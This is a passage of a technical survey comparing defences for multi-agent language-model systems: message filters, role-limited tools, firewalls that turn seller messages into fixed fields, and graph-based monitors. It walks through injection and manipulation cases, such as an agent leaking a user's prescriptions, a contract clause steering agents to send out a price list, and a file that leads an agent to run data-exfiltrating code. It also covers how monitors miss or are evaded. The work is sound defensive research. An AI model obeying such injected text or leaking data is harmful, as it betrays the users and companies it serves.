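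Many of the refused requests would have failed anyway. The share of tasks completed correctly fell by 8.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, by 2.8 on gpt-oss-20b and not at all on gemma-4-12b. The gate's success against the attack was a best case because the researchers took its word lists from the attack templates.

Signatures still help detect tampering and trace a bad message to the agent that sent it. One company can issue all the keys for its own agents, but when agents have different owners, the owners must first agree on whose keys to trust.

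### Limiting tools by role

Limiting each agent's tools by role does not depend on recognising an injection. In Paul and Nandy's system, the retrieval agent could search documents but not run code, and the code agent could run calculations in a restricted environment but not open the compliance databases. A gateway outside the agents enforced these limits and, in the tests, stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

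It did much less against injection as a whole. On its own, it reduced tool-output injection from 43% to 34% and left inter-agent injection at 31%. The remaining attacks presumably did harm through permitted tools or text alone. For example, a hijacked compliance agent can approve a false result without any additional tool.

Controlling when an agent may act, as well as which tools it has, can tighten these limits. Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose ControlValve, which generates a map of the permitted sequences of agent calls and blocks any run that departs from it. It also applies context-dependent rules to each call. A code agent could then run a calculation at the planned step, but not because a document contained an instruction to run one. Such a map would suit a pipeline with predictable steps better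 than an open-ended task.

### Delay and false alarms

Paul and Nandy's filter added 12 milliseconds to each message, and signing added 3. Over 15 messages, they added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7% of a task that otherwise took 4.8 seconds. The monitor ran in parallel, and the tool limits added no delay. The filter was much faster than the Sanitizer because it used a small classifier instead of another call to a large language model.

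Small classifiers can make up for their speed with false alarms. The Protect AI classifier halved GPT-4o's score on ordinary tasks in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests. Paul and Nandy report a false-positive rate of 2.3% for theirs, which sounds low, but a run gives it many chances to be wrong. If the 15 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^15 ≈ 0.30.

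If an attacker targeted one run in 1,000, about 295 clean runs would trigger a false alarm for every run attacked. Keeping false alarms below 5% of clean runs would require a classifier that wrongly flags no more than about 0.34% of messages.

The harm may be small if the system deletes one sentence and continues. But if it sets aside the whole message, the orchestrator may have to repeat the work or finish without it, and the 225 milliseconds don't account for either outcome.

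False alarms are unlikely to be independent. A financial pipeline handles many regulations and contracts, which are full of phrases about what somebody must do. A classifier that mistakes such language for an instruction would probably flag it each time an agent repeated it. False alarms would then affect fewer runs than if they were independent, between 2.3% and 30%, but the same documents would trigger them repeatedly.

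### When a filter can stop an infection

A filter that misses many injections can still stop one from spreading. Suppose that a compromised agent sends an injected message to four others and half of them obey. It infects two agents on average, each of these infects two more, and the number grows. If a filter stops 60% of the messages, the average falls to

4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

Each generation of infections is now smaller than the last, so the spread eventually dies out. In this example, any filter that stops more than half the messages would have that effect.

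An infection that dies out can still reach many agents first. The expected total, counting the first agent, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. That could be nearly all of a six-agent team, though the real figure would be lower because some messages would reach agents that were already infected. A filter that stopped 80% would reduce the expected total to about 1.7. The calculation assumes that a compromised agent sends its four messages only once. If it sent the text to four more agents, the average would double to 1.6 and the infection would grow again.

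The larger problem is that the filters may all miss the same injected texts. If the 60% in the example means that each message has a 60% chance of being stopped, whatever it contains, then a text has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of passing three filters in a row. But if it means that the filter always stops 60% of injected texts and never stops the other 40%, then 40% of texts pass all three, and those texts still infect two agents on average, as if there were no filters.

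A company that installs the same classifier at every boundary is closer to the second case, especially if the injection copies itself word for word. An attacker can also search for text that the classifier misses. The Sanitizer stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo's Slack tasks but failed in 30% of cases once the attacks changed. Text that passes one copy of a filter will probably pass the next. If agents reword the message between boundaries, the filters receive different texts and their mistakes may overlap less.

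Paul and Nandy revised their payloads only against the agents' system prompts, not against the four defences together, and they accept that an adaptive attacker might do better. They argue that such an attacker would also have to get past the signatures and the tool limits. The tool limits are a real obstacle, but signatures don't stop a hijacked agent, because its messages are validly signed.

Checks of different kinds are less likely to miss the same attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, software that tested written conditions caught 78.7% of bad decisions under attack, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%. The software also raised fewer false alarms. This was possible because the tasks had requirements that could be written as exact conditions, such as a limit on a sum. A request to summarise a company's prospects has few such requirements.

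If Paul and Nandy's four defences had failed independently, multiplying their separate effects would leave 1.3% of cascading attacks successful. The reported rate was 3.4%, which suggests that some attacks could get past several different defences, although the faults in the table make this uncertain. For the other three categories, the combined defences did better than the same multiplication predicts.

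## Replacing free text with fixed fields: firewalls between a personal assistant and outside agents

Paul and Nandy's filter inspects a message and then delivers it, so the receiving agent still reads the sender's own words. Their six agents all worked for one company, but a personal assistant planning a holiday has to negotiate with agents owned by hotels, airlines and insurers, businesses that want to make a sale. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the assistant should never read those agents' sentences. The term comes from network security, where a firewall controls traffic between trusted and untrusted systems. The paper's incoming firewall turns each message into a list of fixed fields, and its outgoing firewall makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant receives it.

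### Harmful requests that look like ordinary business

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) introduced the benchmark later used to test the firewalls. In each conversation, a user's assistant plans a trip, a house purchase or a set of insurance policies with one outside agent representing the seller. The assistant can search the user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records, and has simulated tools for sending email, changing the calendar or cancelling insurance. The outside agent can only write messages.

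A privacy attack tries to obtain data that the task does not require. In one conversation, a travel agency's agent said that the climbing and diving companies needed a medical check for liability reasons, and asked for the user's prescriptions. GPT-5 sent the full list, which included an antidepressant.

A security attack tries to cause a harmful action or a poor choice. In one example, a house buyer wants viewings arranged around existing appointments, but the estate agent's AI agent suggests cancelling a fertility consultation and a counselling session to make the house hunt less stressful. In other attacks, the seller adds expensive extras that the user never requested.

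None of these messages tells the assistant to ignore its instructions. Hotels do ask about allergies, and buyers do move appointments, so whether a request is harmful depends on the user and the task.

### Why not fix the plan in advance?

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that CaMeL, which fixes its plan before any outside text arrives, doesn't suit open negotiation because the user's request doesn't contain enough information to plan from. For example, an assistant might look for activities only if there is enough money left after paying for the hotel. During the negotiation, the hotel may also withdraw the room, offer another or ask an unexpected question.

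A plan can contain branches and loops, such as asking for offers until one costs less than €150, but it cannot contain the answer to a question that nobody foresaw. A looser step, such as "answer the hotel's questions", would allow the prescriptions to leak. The argument is persuasive, though Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test CaMeL on these conversations. Their own design also requires some foresight, because it fixes the kinds of information that a seller may send, but it leaves the order of the steps to the assistant.

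The paper rejects using classifiers to detect manipulative messages because an attacker needs only one that looks ordinary enough to get through. The request for prescriptions, for example, contains no injected command for a guard classifier to find.

### From a hotel message to a list of fields

For each domain, the incoming firewall has a list of between 112 and 217 permitted keys and a rule for each key's value. Most values must come from a fixed set (a room is standard, superior, deluxe, a suite or "other") or have a specified type, such as a star rating from 1 to 5. Some values combine types, such as a pair of dates. A few keys accept free text, mainly for hotel and airline names.

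A message passes through three steps:

1. A language model reads the message and the list of keys, and fills in the keys that apply.
2. Ordinary software checks each entry. It deletes any unknown key, any value outside the permitted set, and any number or date that breaks its rule.
3. The software replaces each name with an identifier, because a hotel's name could itself contain an instruction.

The assistant receives only the result. It replies in ordinary prose, and the software restores the real names before sending the reply. The hotel's agent can keep writing normal messages, so its owner does not have to adopt a new format.

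Abdelnabi and colleagues follow a travel agent's message about two hotels in Berlin through these steps.

| Content of the message | What the firewall does | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, 15 to 18 March | Accepts both dates | The same dates |
| The hotels' names | Replaces them | "hotel_1" and "hotel_2" |
| First hotel: four stars, €145 a night, breakfast included | Accepts each value | The same details |
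| Request for the name of the user's employer | Deletes an unknown key | Nothing |
| Claim that corporate rates could save 15–20% | Deletes unknown keys | Nothing |
| Question about the user's usual budget | Accepts a permitted request | A "yes" beside "budget confirmation needed" |
| Praise for the first hotel's spa | Has no field for it in the result | Nothing |

The language model in the first step reads hostile text, so an attacker may fool it. In this example it created keys for the employer's name and the sales talk, and the software deleted those keys because they were not on the list. The design therefore guarantees that an attacker's sentences never reach the assistant, however they are worded.

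The software does not guarantee that the fields match the message. If the seller described a room as non-refundable and the model recorded "free" cancellation, the software would accept the entry, because both are permitted values.

### Making personal data less specific

The outgoing firewall sits between the user's records and the assistant. When the assistant looks something up, a separate language model rewrites the result according to written rules. This model receives only the record and the rules, not the outside agent's messages or the assistant's query, so the outside agent cannot manipulate it into revealing more. Abdelnabi and colleagues put the firewall there because a filter on the assistant's replies would process text that the outside agent had already influenced.

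In the paper's example, a record names a 45-year-old managing director, his wife, and their children aged 16 and 12. The assistant learns that there are two adults, a teenager and a child. The street address becomes "Paris area", medical check-ups on 10 and 12 June become two unavailable dates, and the passport details are removed. The €8,000 budget, a strawberry allergy and the need for wheelchair access stay, because the travel agent needs them.

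Earlier designs either passed on an item whole or blocked it. Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues published one of these, AirGapAgent, in 2024. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted it and tested it with GPT-5 on two travel profiles. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against AirGapAgent and 5.5% against the two firewalls. For data that the task needed in some form, the rates were 76.2% and 23.8%, respectively.

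This comparison favours the firewalls because it set two filters against one and used the same two profiles from which the researchers had derived their rules. But the outgoing firewall alone kept the rate to 29.3% over all four travel profiles, so making data less specific probably protects it much better than simply passing or blocking it.

Three of the published examples show what this protection can do to the truth of a reply, although Abdelnabi and colleagues present them as successes:

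- A user paid €320 a month for three insurance policies. The firewall changed this to a "moderate range" of €100–200, and the assistant asked the insurer for quotes in that range.
- A courier was supposed to deliver diving equipment to the user's home. The assistant asked for delivery to "the London area", which no courier could do if the service were real.
- When the diving company asked about prescriptions, the assistant no longer listed them. It told the company that the user had no medical requirements that would affect participation, although it had no basis for saying so.

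The language model that judged these conversations checked for leaked data and rated the insurance reply 9 out of 10 for appropriateness. A safer reply to the diving company would have said that the user must answer the medical questions in person.

Several vague facts can also identify someone when combined. A family of four from the Paris area with a strawberry allergy, a wheelchair user and two particular unavailable dates may be unique. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept this, but say their firewall still reveals less than sharing the same items in full. They suggest it could also consider combinations, for example by making a rare allergy less specific when the region is small.

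### Learning the rules from sample conversations

Claude Sonnet 4 derived the fields and rules from recorded conversations involving two user profiles in each domain. For the incoming firewall, it used only harmless conversations and listed the kinds of information that sellers and assistants exchanged, because attack conversations would have introduced fields that no honest seller needs, such as a full medical history.

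The outgoing firewall's guidelines came from comparing harmless conversations with 38 sampled attacks, 21 on privacy and 17 on security. Harmless conversations alone might have produced rules that were too permissive, because language models tend to share too much, and attacks alone would have produced rules that blocked useful data. The resulting guidelines were 54 lines long for insurance, 109 for travel and 203 for property.

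The method needed little data in a small test with GPT-5 on 12 privacy and 12 security attacks. Without firewalls, 10 of the privacy attacks and six of the security attacks succeeded. Rules learned from both profiles stopped all 24. Rules learned from only one profile let one privacy attack through, and rules learned from a quarter of the original data let one security attack through.

Real conversations would be harder to learn from. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using pilot projects, early users' logs or customer-service transcripts. They warn that these record what people did, which may differ from what they would want on reflection. Logs are also unlabelled, so an attack could go unnoticed in a conversation assumed to be harmless, and its request could become a permitted key.

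### Results on 864 attacks

ConVerse contains 611 privacy attacks and 253 security attacks across three domains and 12 user profiles. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the profiles, records, offers and attacks, and the researchers refined and checked them. About a third of the privacy attacks target data unrelated to the task, and slightly fewer target related data that should stay private. The rest target data that the assistant should share only in a less specific form. Most of the security attacks are upselling attempts.

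GPT-5 judged each conversation by comparing it with prepared answers that listed the private text, the acceptable version and the attacker's goal. The table shows attack success with and without both firewalls, and the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant completed during the privacy attacks.

| Model | Privacy: without | Privacy: with | Security: without | Security: with | Plan completed: without | Plan completed: with |
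|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 10.2% | 60.4% | 3.4% | 96.6% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 16.8% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% | 10.2% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (travel only) | 67.2% | 9.2% | 32.6% | 2.3% | 90.5% | 86.7% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues say that the firewalls reduce usefulness little or not at all. Assistants running on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more of the plan with the firewalls, perhaps because they had less irrelevant text to read. But GPT-5 completed about five percentage points less, which chance would not easily explain. It lost only one point in travel, so most of the drop came from insurance and property. The chosen hotels, houses and policies matched users' preferences slightly better with the firewalls for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score barely changed under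 the privacy attacks.

Gomaa and colleagues also tested three other models without firewalls, on travel only. Privacy attacks succeeded 68.0% of the time against Grok 3, 53.4% against o3-mini and 32.5% against Claude Haiku 3.5. Security attacks succeeded 42.9%, 17.7% and 2.2% of the time, respectively. Haiku completed only 65% of the plan, so its lower rates may be partly due to doing less of the task.

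Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The firewall paper makes this less certain, because in each run the same model played both the assistant and the outside agent and simulated the user's records. Its unprotected results match those in *ConVerse* exactly, so both papers probably report the same runs. GPT-5's assistant may have leaked more than Gemini Flash's partly because it faced a more persuasive attacker.

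The rules also protected users whose profiles the researchers had not used to learn the rules. In travel, GPT-5's privacy rate was 9.1% for the two new profiles and 6.4% for the two original ones. This is a mild test of generalisation, because Claude Sonnet 4 generated all four users and their attacks and also wrote the rules. Real sellers may make requests that the model would not have generated.

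### What each firewall contributes

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls separately with GPT-5 on the travel conversations.

| Firewalls in use | Privacy attack success | Security attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Outgoing only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Incoming only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The incoming firewall protected privacy better than the outgoing firewall, which was designed for that purpose. The incoming firewall deletes a request for prescriptions before the assistant can answer, whereas the outgoing one only limits what the assistant can say in reply. If the two had worked independently, 6.8% of privacy attacks would have passed both, close to the 7.8% observed, so they seem to stop largely different attacks.

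The incoming firewall was enough for security. The rates of 1.1% and 3.3% correspond to one and three successful attacks out of about 92. The outgoing firewall alone prevented almost half of the security attacks, perhaps because an assistant that cannot see what an appointment is for has less reason to accept a pretext for cancelling it.

In most of the remaining privacy failures, the assistant gave more detail than the prepared answer did. One assistant, for example, mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving instead of "high-risk adventure activities". A company that books dives needs the more exact version, so the 10.2% includes some leaks that few users would mind. The same strict standard inflates the figures without firewalls but does not fully account for them, because Claude Sonnet 4 without firewalls also gave out wholly unrelated data in 58% of such attacks in insurance and 72% in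 property.

### The third firewall in the first version

Abdelnabi and colleagues published the first version of their paper in early 2025 and have since rewritten it. The first version reported that leaks of private data fell from 70% to less than 2%, and that attacks deleting calendar entries fell from 45% to 0%. It covered only travel and used fewer than ten attacks, so its figures can't be compared with the current ones.

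It also had a third firewall, the "trajectory firewall", which made the assistant check its next step against rules learned from earlier simulations and correct itself. It was meant for attacks such as upselling, in which every message is acceptable but the final choice is harmful.

The current version omits it, and upselling is now the main security weakness. In about three-quarters of the remaining failures, the seller steered the assistant towards a product the user did not need, mostly in insurance. The offers had valid fields and no sales talk, but the assistant still accepted them. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the solution is to teach the assistant its user's preferences, and that no filter on the channel can solve the problem.

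The other quarter involved no outside influence. One user wanted the assistant to tell a manager about some dates when the user would be unavailable, but it also sent details of the holiday. A check on the assistant's own actions, such as the third firewall, might have caught some failures of both kinds.

### An attacker who knows the fields

Abdelnabi and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who knew the permitted fields and revised messages to exploit them. Gomaa and colleagues likewise leave adversarial search and human attackers to future work. The outside agents in Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests pursued a prepared goal through conversation and gave up after a few refusals. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a low attack success rate against such agents is weak evidence of how well the defence would resist a determined attacker.

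*AgentSys* (2026) offers some evidence from a related design. Its worker agents read untrusted tool output and return only structured values to a parent agent, after software has checked their format. The researchers wrote an attack that tried to hide instructions inside a correctly formatted reply, and used an automated method to refine others. Both kinds of attack had limited success on AgentDojo.

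That supports the narrower claim that fixed fields make it hard to pass instructions to the next agent. But a seller's agent that understood the fields would probably stop trying to do so. It could instead mark every cheap room as unavailable, or ask only the permitted questions. The firewall let through the budget question in the Berlin message, and the outgoing rules allow the assistant to state the trip's budget. The seller could then offer rooms priced just below that budget.

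### A false price in a valid field

A hotel can lie about its price, rating or cancellation terms and still pass the software's checks, which confirm that a price is a number but not that it is true. *AegisUI* (2026) describes the same weakness in the structured instructions that software uses to draw an agent's buttons and forms. An attacker's instructions pass the format check, but a harmless label may hide a destructive action.

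Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude false data from the threats they address, and concede that the firewall may make it more convincing. If a suspiciously cheap offer comes with urgent sales talk, both the price and the sales talk are reasons for the assistant to doubt it, but the firewall removes the sales talk. They argue that to use that clue, an assistant would have to read the sales talk without being persuaded by it. They also argue that fraud is much older than language models, and that markets already deal with it through booking confirmations, platforms that verify sellers, reputation systems and legal liability.

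This answer is reasonable for a hotel that sells through a large booking site, but weaker for an unknown agent on an open network. The researchers acknowledge that future networks may lack such institutions. They suggest checking prices against a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. The software that holds the real names would have to look up the price, because the assistant knows the hotel only as "hotel_1".

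The same limit applies to the supplier's contract, in which a hidden passage made the company's price list a condition of renewal. If the fields for renewals were only a date, a fee and a notice period, the false condition would disappear. But some suppliers ask for documents before they renew. If the sample conversations had included such requests, there would be a field for required documents, and the attacker could use it to request the price list.

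### Useful content that has no field

The assistant never learned about the spa in the Berlin message or the corporate discount, which may have been genuine. These losses are small, but suppose a hotel warned the Paris family that its lift would be out of order that week. If the list had no key for temporary faults, the firewall would delete the warning and the assistant would book the hotel for a wheelchair user. The assistant could not ask about the omission because it would not know that anything had been deleted.

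Abdelnabi and colleagues propose learning more keys from new harmless conversations when a list proves too narrow, but this repairs the list only after somebody has noticed the problem. The firewall could also add a note to a message when it removes something, so that the user could read the original. An attacker might abuse these notes to demand the user's attention, but the original text would reach the user without passing through the assistant.

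Each new key makes the list more useful but less restrictive, because it gives a dishonest seller another field to fill. Travel, property and insurance suit the method because most of what a seller needs to say fits a number, a date or a short set of choices. Open-ended collaboration and programming would need many more free-text fields. The firewall could only replace that text with identifiers, and an assistant cannot discuss a design it sees only as "proposal_1". The researchers call the boundary between suitable and unsuitable domains an open question.

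### One language for each kind of business

A user who buys a house, insures it and books a holiday needs three sets of fields and three sets of privacy rules. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this separation desirable, following Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as a flow of information that suits its context. For example, the travel rules let information about allergies through, but the property rules block it.

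Someone still has to produce and maintain each set. The conversion happens on the user's side, so one assistant's developer could do this without agreeing on standards with the owners of other agents. The firewalls add a modest amount of computation. Each makes one call to a language model per turn, and neither reads the earlier conversation, so the extra work per turn does not grow as the negotiation continues. The tests used large models for the firewalls, but the researchers expect that smaller ones could do the job.

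The design also assumes that the user's own records contain no injected instructions. One in the user's inbox would reach the assistant from the trusted side, so a real system would need other defences there.

The firewalls cover a conversation with only one outside agent. An assistant that arranges a trip and its medical insurance together would need health details for the insurer, but the travel rules would withhold them from the hotel. Once the assistant has those details, no software checks the prose it writes to either company. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open how rules for different contexts should combine when one assistant deals with several businesses at once.

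## Watching the pattern of messages: monitors built on the communication graph

A boundary filter or firewall checks one message at a time. A monitor stores messages and assesses the agents that sent them or the routes they took. It can combine evidence that is too weak to act on in a single message, such as an agent pushing the same wrong answer for three rounds, or a request reaching an agent with no part in the task. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends a separate monitoring layer because each agent sees only its own part of the conversation, which is too little to detect collusion. Paul and Nandy's six-agent pipeline included a simple monitor that compared the flow of messages with an expected pattern.

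A monitor's false alarms can also do more harm than a filter's, because a filter blocks one message while a monitor may silence an honest agent for the rest of the task. A monitor also needs time to gather evidence about an agent, so the attacker's first messages usually reach other agents.

### Turning a conversation into a graph

Most of these monitors treat the system as a graph in which each agent is a node and each message channel is an edge from sender to receiver. A text-embedding model turns every message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each node has a vector for what its agent has written, and each edge can have one for the messages sent along it.

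A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using those of the agents that write to it:

*h*ᵢ′ = C(*h*ᵢ, A{ψ(*h*ⱼ, *e*ⱼᵢ) for every agent *j* that writes to *i*})

Here *h*ᵢ describes agent *i*, and *e*ⱼᵢ describes the messages from *j* to *i*. The function ψ merges each sender's vector with its messages, A pools the results (for example, by averaging), and C combines the pooled result with the agent's own vector. Repeating the step brings in information from agents two or more links away. A last function turns the agent's final vector into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

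Two identical replies can therefore get different scores. "The answer is B" is unremarkable from an agent whose neighbours gave reasons for B, but odd from one whose neighbours all argued for C.

### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network of this kind on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. The agents answered commonsense, exam and school maths questions over several rounds, in graphs with between a fifth and all of the possible links. The researchers had made some agents attackers, so they could label each agent as attacker or honest, and the network learned to tell the two apart.

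They tested three attacks:

- In the wrong-answer attack, which they call prompt injection, an agent's system prompt told it to persuade the others of a given answer.
- In the tool attack, an agent took a malicious instruction from a tool's output and passed it on. This is the closest of the three to inter-agent injection.
- In the memory attack, false messages in an agent's memory led it to spread false conclusions.

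After each round, G-Safeguard scores every agent and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags. Flagged agents still receive messages but can no longer send them to other agents.

The table shows the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly after three rounds. The wrong-answer results are for commonsense questions.

| Topology | Wrong answer, DeepSeek-V3: without | With | Tool attack, GPT-4o-mini: without | With | Tool attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku: without | With |
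|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 55% | 31% | 37% | 3% | 21% | 29% |
| Tree | 63% | 29% | 48% | 4% | 26% | 29% |
| Star | 74% | 29% | 40% | 4% | 17% | 25% |
| Random graph | 76% | 32% | 26% | 3% | 18% | 24% |

About 24% of the DeepSeek agents were already wrong before they exchanged any messages, so G-Safeguard prevented most of the spread it could have. The benefit was largest in the star and random graphs, where wrong answers had spread furthest.

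In all four topologies, tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The defence also did not help against tool attacks on DeepSeek-V3 in the chain or the tree. Cutting links may have removed honest agents' objections along with the attackers' messages, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Averaged over five models and four topologies, the defence reduced attack success by about 21 percentage points for wrong answers to commonsense questions, 13 for tool attacks and 15 for memory attacks. The published average for memory attacks is 16.3, but it includes one difference that does not match the rates beside it.

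A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on much larger ones. After three rounds, it reduced attack success from 51% to 12% in a team of 65 agents and from 23% to 2% in a team of 80.

G-Safeguard acts only after a round has ended, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker will already have compromised some agents by then. Those agents can still change their answers in the next round of a debate, but they can't take back an email they have already sent. The attackers in these tests were also instructed to mislead the team throughout, which gave the detector repeated evidence, whereas the reader in the contract example was honest and passed on a single false sentence.

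### BlindGuard: learning from normal conversations alone

A detector trained on labelled attacks may miss new kinds. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained theirs, *BlindGuard*, only on conversations without attackers. BlindGuard represents each agent as a vector built from its own reply, the average of its neighbours' replies and the average for the whole team. The researchers created artificial attackers by adding random noise to some of these vectors, then trained the network to place normal agents close together and the noisy ones far away. In use, BlindGuard gives higher scores to agents that are less like the rest of the team, and cuts all links to and from the three highest scorers.

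The table compares attack success for GPT-4o-mini agents after three rounds. In the last three columns, G-Safeguard was trained on wrong-answer attacks and tested on memory attacks.

| Topology | Tool attack: no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | New memory attack: no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48.0% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Tree | 45.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 21.3% | 16.7% | 8.0% |
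| Star | 43.6% | 6.9% | 12.6% | 27.0% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Random graph | 39.8% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 24.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

G-Safeguard was better at detecting the kind of attack it had trained on, and BlindGuard was at least as good against a new kind. One measure of detection is the chance that a detector rates an attacker as more suspicious than an honest agent, which is 50% for random guessing. G-Safeguard scored 94–96% on the memory attacks it had trained on but only 60–64% on the new kind, where BlindGuard scored 73–79%.

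Every test had exactly three attackers, and each detector flagged exactly three agents. In a run without an attack, the same rule would silence three honest agents. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging any agent above a fixed score. This worked about as well in most cases, but memory attacks succeeded more often in the star and the random graph, at 15–16% instead of about 9%. The tests included no runs without an attack, so they did not measure how often either version would cut off honest agents in such runs.

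The graph may also matter less than the design suggests, because much of the evidence was apparently in the agents' replies themselves. Miao and colleagues tested a simpler detector that compared the replies and ignored the links between agents. On memory attacks, its detection score was 71–75%, against 73–76% for BlindGuard. On wrong-answer attacks, it scored slightly higher than BlindGuard in the random graph (78% against 75%) but far lower in the star (66% against 86%).

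BlindGuard remained effective when attackers tried to avoid detection. In one test, each attacker imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for the wrong one, and attack success stayed between 21% and 28%, close to the ordinary results. In another, one attacker wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from the others. In the star network, attack success was 17.3% with BlindGuard, 20.0% with G-Safeguard and 35.7% with neither. But the researchers did not keep revising these attacks until they worked.

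Comparing each agent with the rest of the team works best when all the agents are answering the same question. In a team of specialists, a payments agent and a translator write very different messages, so being unusual is weaker evidence that an agent has been compromised. The comparison can also flag honest agents once attackers have persuaded most of the team, because an agent that still gives the right answer then differs from the majority.

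### When every message passes but the route is abnormal

The contract example shows what a route monitor can add. Suppose a separate files agent holds the company's price list. The employee has asked only for a renewal date to go to finance, but the contract contains the false condition about the price list.

| Step | Message | Result of a text filter | Usual for this task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to reader | Find the renewal date | Ordinary task | Yes |
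| Reader to orchestrator | The date, and a price list due on renewal | Ordinary finding | Yes |
| Orchestrator to files agent | Fetch the price list | Ordinary task | No |
| Files agent to orchestrator | The price list | Ordinary reply | No |
| Orchestrator to email agent | Send the list to the supplier | Ordinary task | No |

The usual route runs from the orchestrator to the reader and back, then to the email agent and finance. Suppose the company has logs of 500 earlier contract tasks. The files agent took part in 40 of them, 50 ended with an email to an outside address, and no task included both. If the two events were unrelated, about four tasks (500 × 0.08 × 0.10) should have included both. A monitor that scored each link separately would find two uncommon links, but it would miss that the combination had never occurred, which a monitor that scored the whole route would detect. The new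 combination is a good reason to hold the email and ask the employee, but it doesn't prove an attack, because the first genuine request for documents from a supplier would produce the same route.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks routes as well as agents and messages. Its graph includes tools as nodes and tool calls as edges. Before the system runs, a language model reads the agents' roles and permissions and proposes lists of normal and dangerous routes, and security experts correct them. He, Wu and colleagues chose not to treat every unexpected route as an attack because that would raise too many false alarms.

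During a run, SentinelAgent checks at three levels:

1. At each node, it checks whether the agent or tool is acting within its role.
2. At each edge, it looks for injected instructions or unauthorised changes to the task.
3. Along each path, it looks for a match with a known dangerous route.

If a path matches, SentinelAgent repeats the first two checks with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

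He and colleagues demonstrated the design on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. In Magentic-One, a text file contained the claim that its contents could be read only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reported this, the orchestrator told another agent to run the code, and the code uploaded a local file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the attack from the file to the upload. It also detected both attacks on the email assistant. The researchers used only a few attacks, which they built themselves, so the demonstrations do not establish a detection rate.

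These examples suggest that a message's route is seldom enough on its own to identify an attack. An attack on the email assistant followed the same path as a normal automatic reply, so the monitor had to rely on the message's contents and the recipient's address. In Magentic-One, He and colleagues describe reading a document and then analysing it with code as typical harmless work, but the attack took the same route.

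### SAIGuard: predicting a message's effect before delivery

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard respond only after an agent has written something suspicious. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate, before the recipient reads a message, how it would affect the team.

SAIGuard keeps a vector for each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages. When a new message arrives, it adds the message to a copy of the recipient's vector and runs a graph neural network to predict the agents' states, with each layer standing for one round of conversation. The prediction is rough because SAIGuard does not run the agents themselves. A second network, trained on clean runs, then reconstructs the predicted states. It is less accurate on unfamiliar states, so a large error suggests an abnormal message. SAIGuard sets thresholds from the errors in clean runs and flags the message if the error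 for the whole system or for any one agent exceeds its threshold. Adding agents therefore makes false alarms more likely, as repeating checks does in the financial pipeline.

The case for looking at the whole system comes from a pilot study in which Shi and colleagues attacked one of six agents through a tool. No agent's state changed by more than 3.00%, but the system's combined state changed by 51.78%. They conclude that small local changes can add up to a large one. But the 51.78% figure depends heavily on how the states are combined. If six similar vectors each change by at most 3%, their average also changes by only about 3%. It could change by half only if the original vectors nearly cancelled out. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the attack changed half of what the system did.

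SAIGuard blocks malicious messages that come from outside. If an attacker has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard deletes it and asks the sender to rewrite it. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced attack success more than defences that act afterwards, and kept the system useful. Rewriting works when an honest sender's message was altered in transit, which a signature would also detect. It would do little in the contract example, because the orchestrator has accepted the false condition and would probably write the same order again.

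### Five questions for comparing monitors

Yang and colleagues propose describing any defence by the path it blocks, what it observes, what it can change, what it must trust and what it can recover. The table describes the four monitors in this way.

| Monitor | Path blocked | What it observes | What it can change | What it must trust | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Further messages from a flagged agent | All agents' messages, after each round | Outgoing links | Labels from known attacks | Answers that agents correct in later rounds |
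| BlindGuard | Further messages to and from a flagged agent | All agents' replies and links | Links in both directions | Clean training data and a mostly honest team | Answers that agents correct in later rounds |
| SentinelAgent | Known dangerous routes and suspicious messages | Messages, tool calls, roles and permissions | Messages and the continuation of a run | The monitor's own models and its list of routes | A trace that helps staff find the cause |
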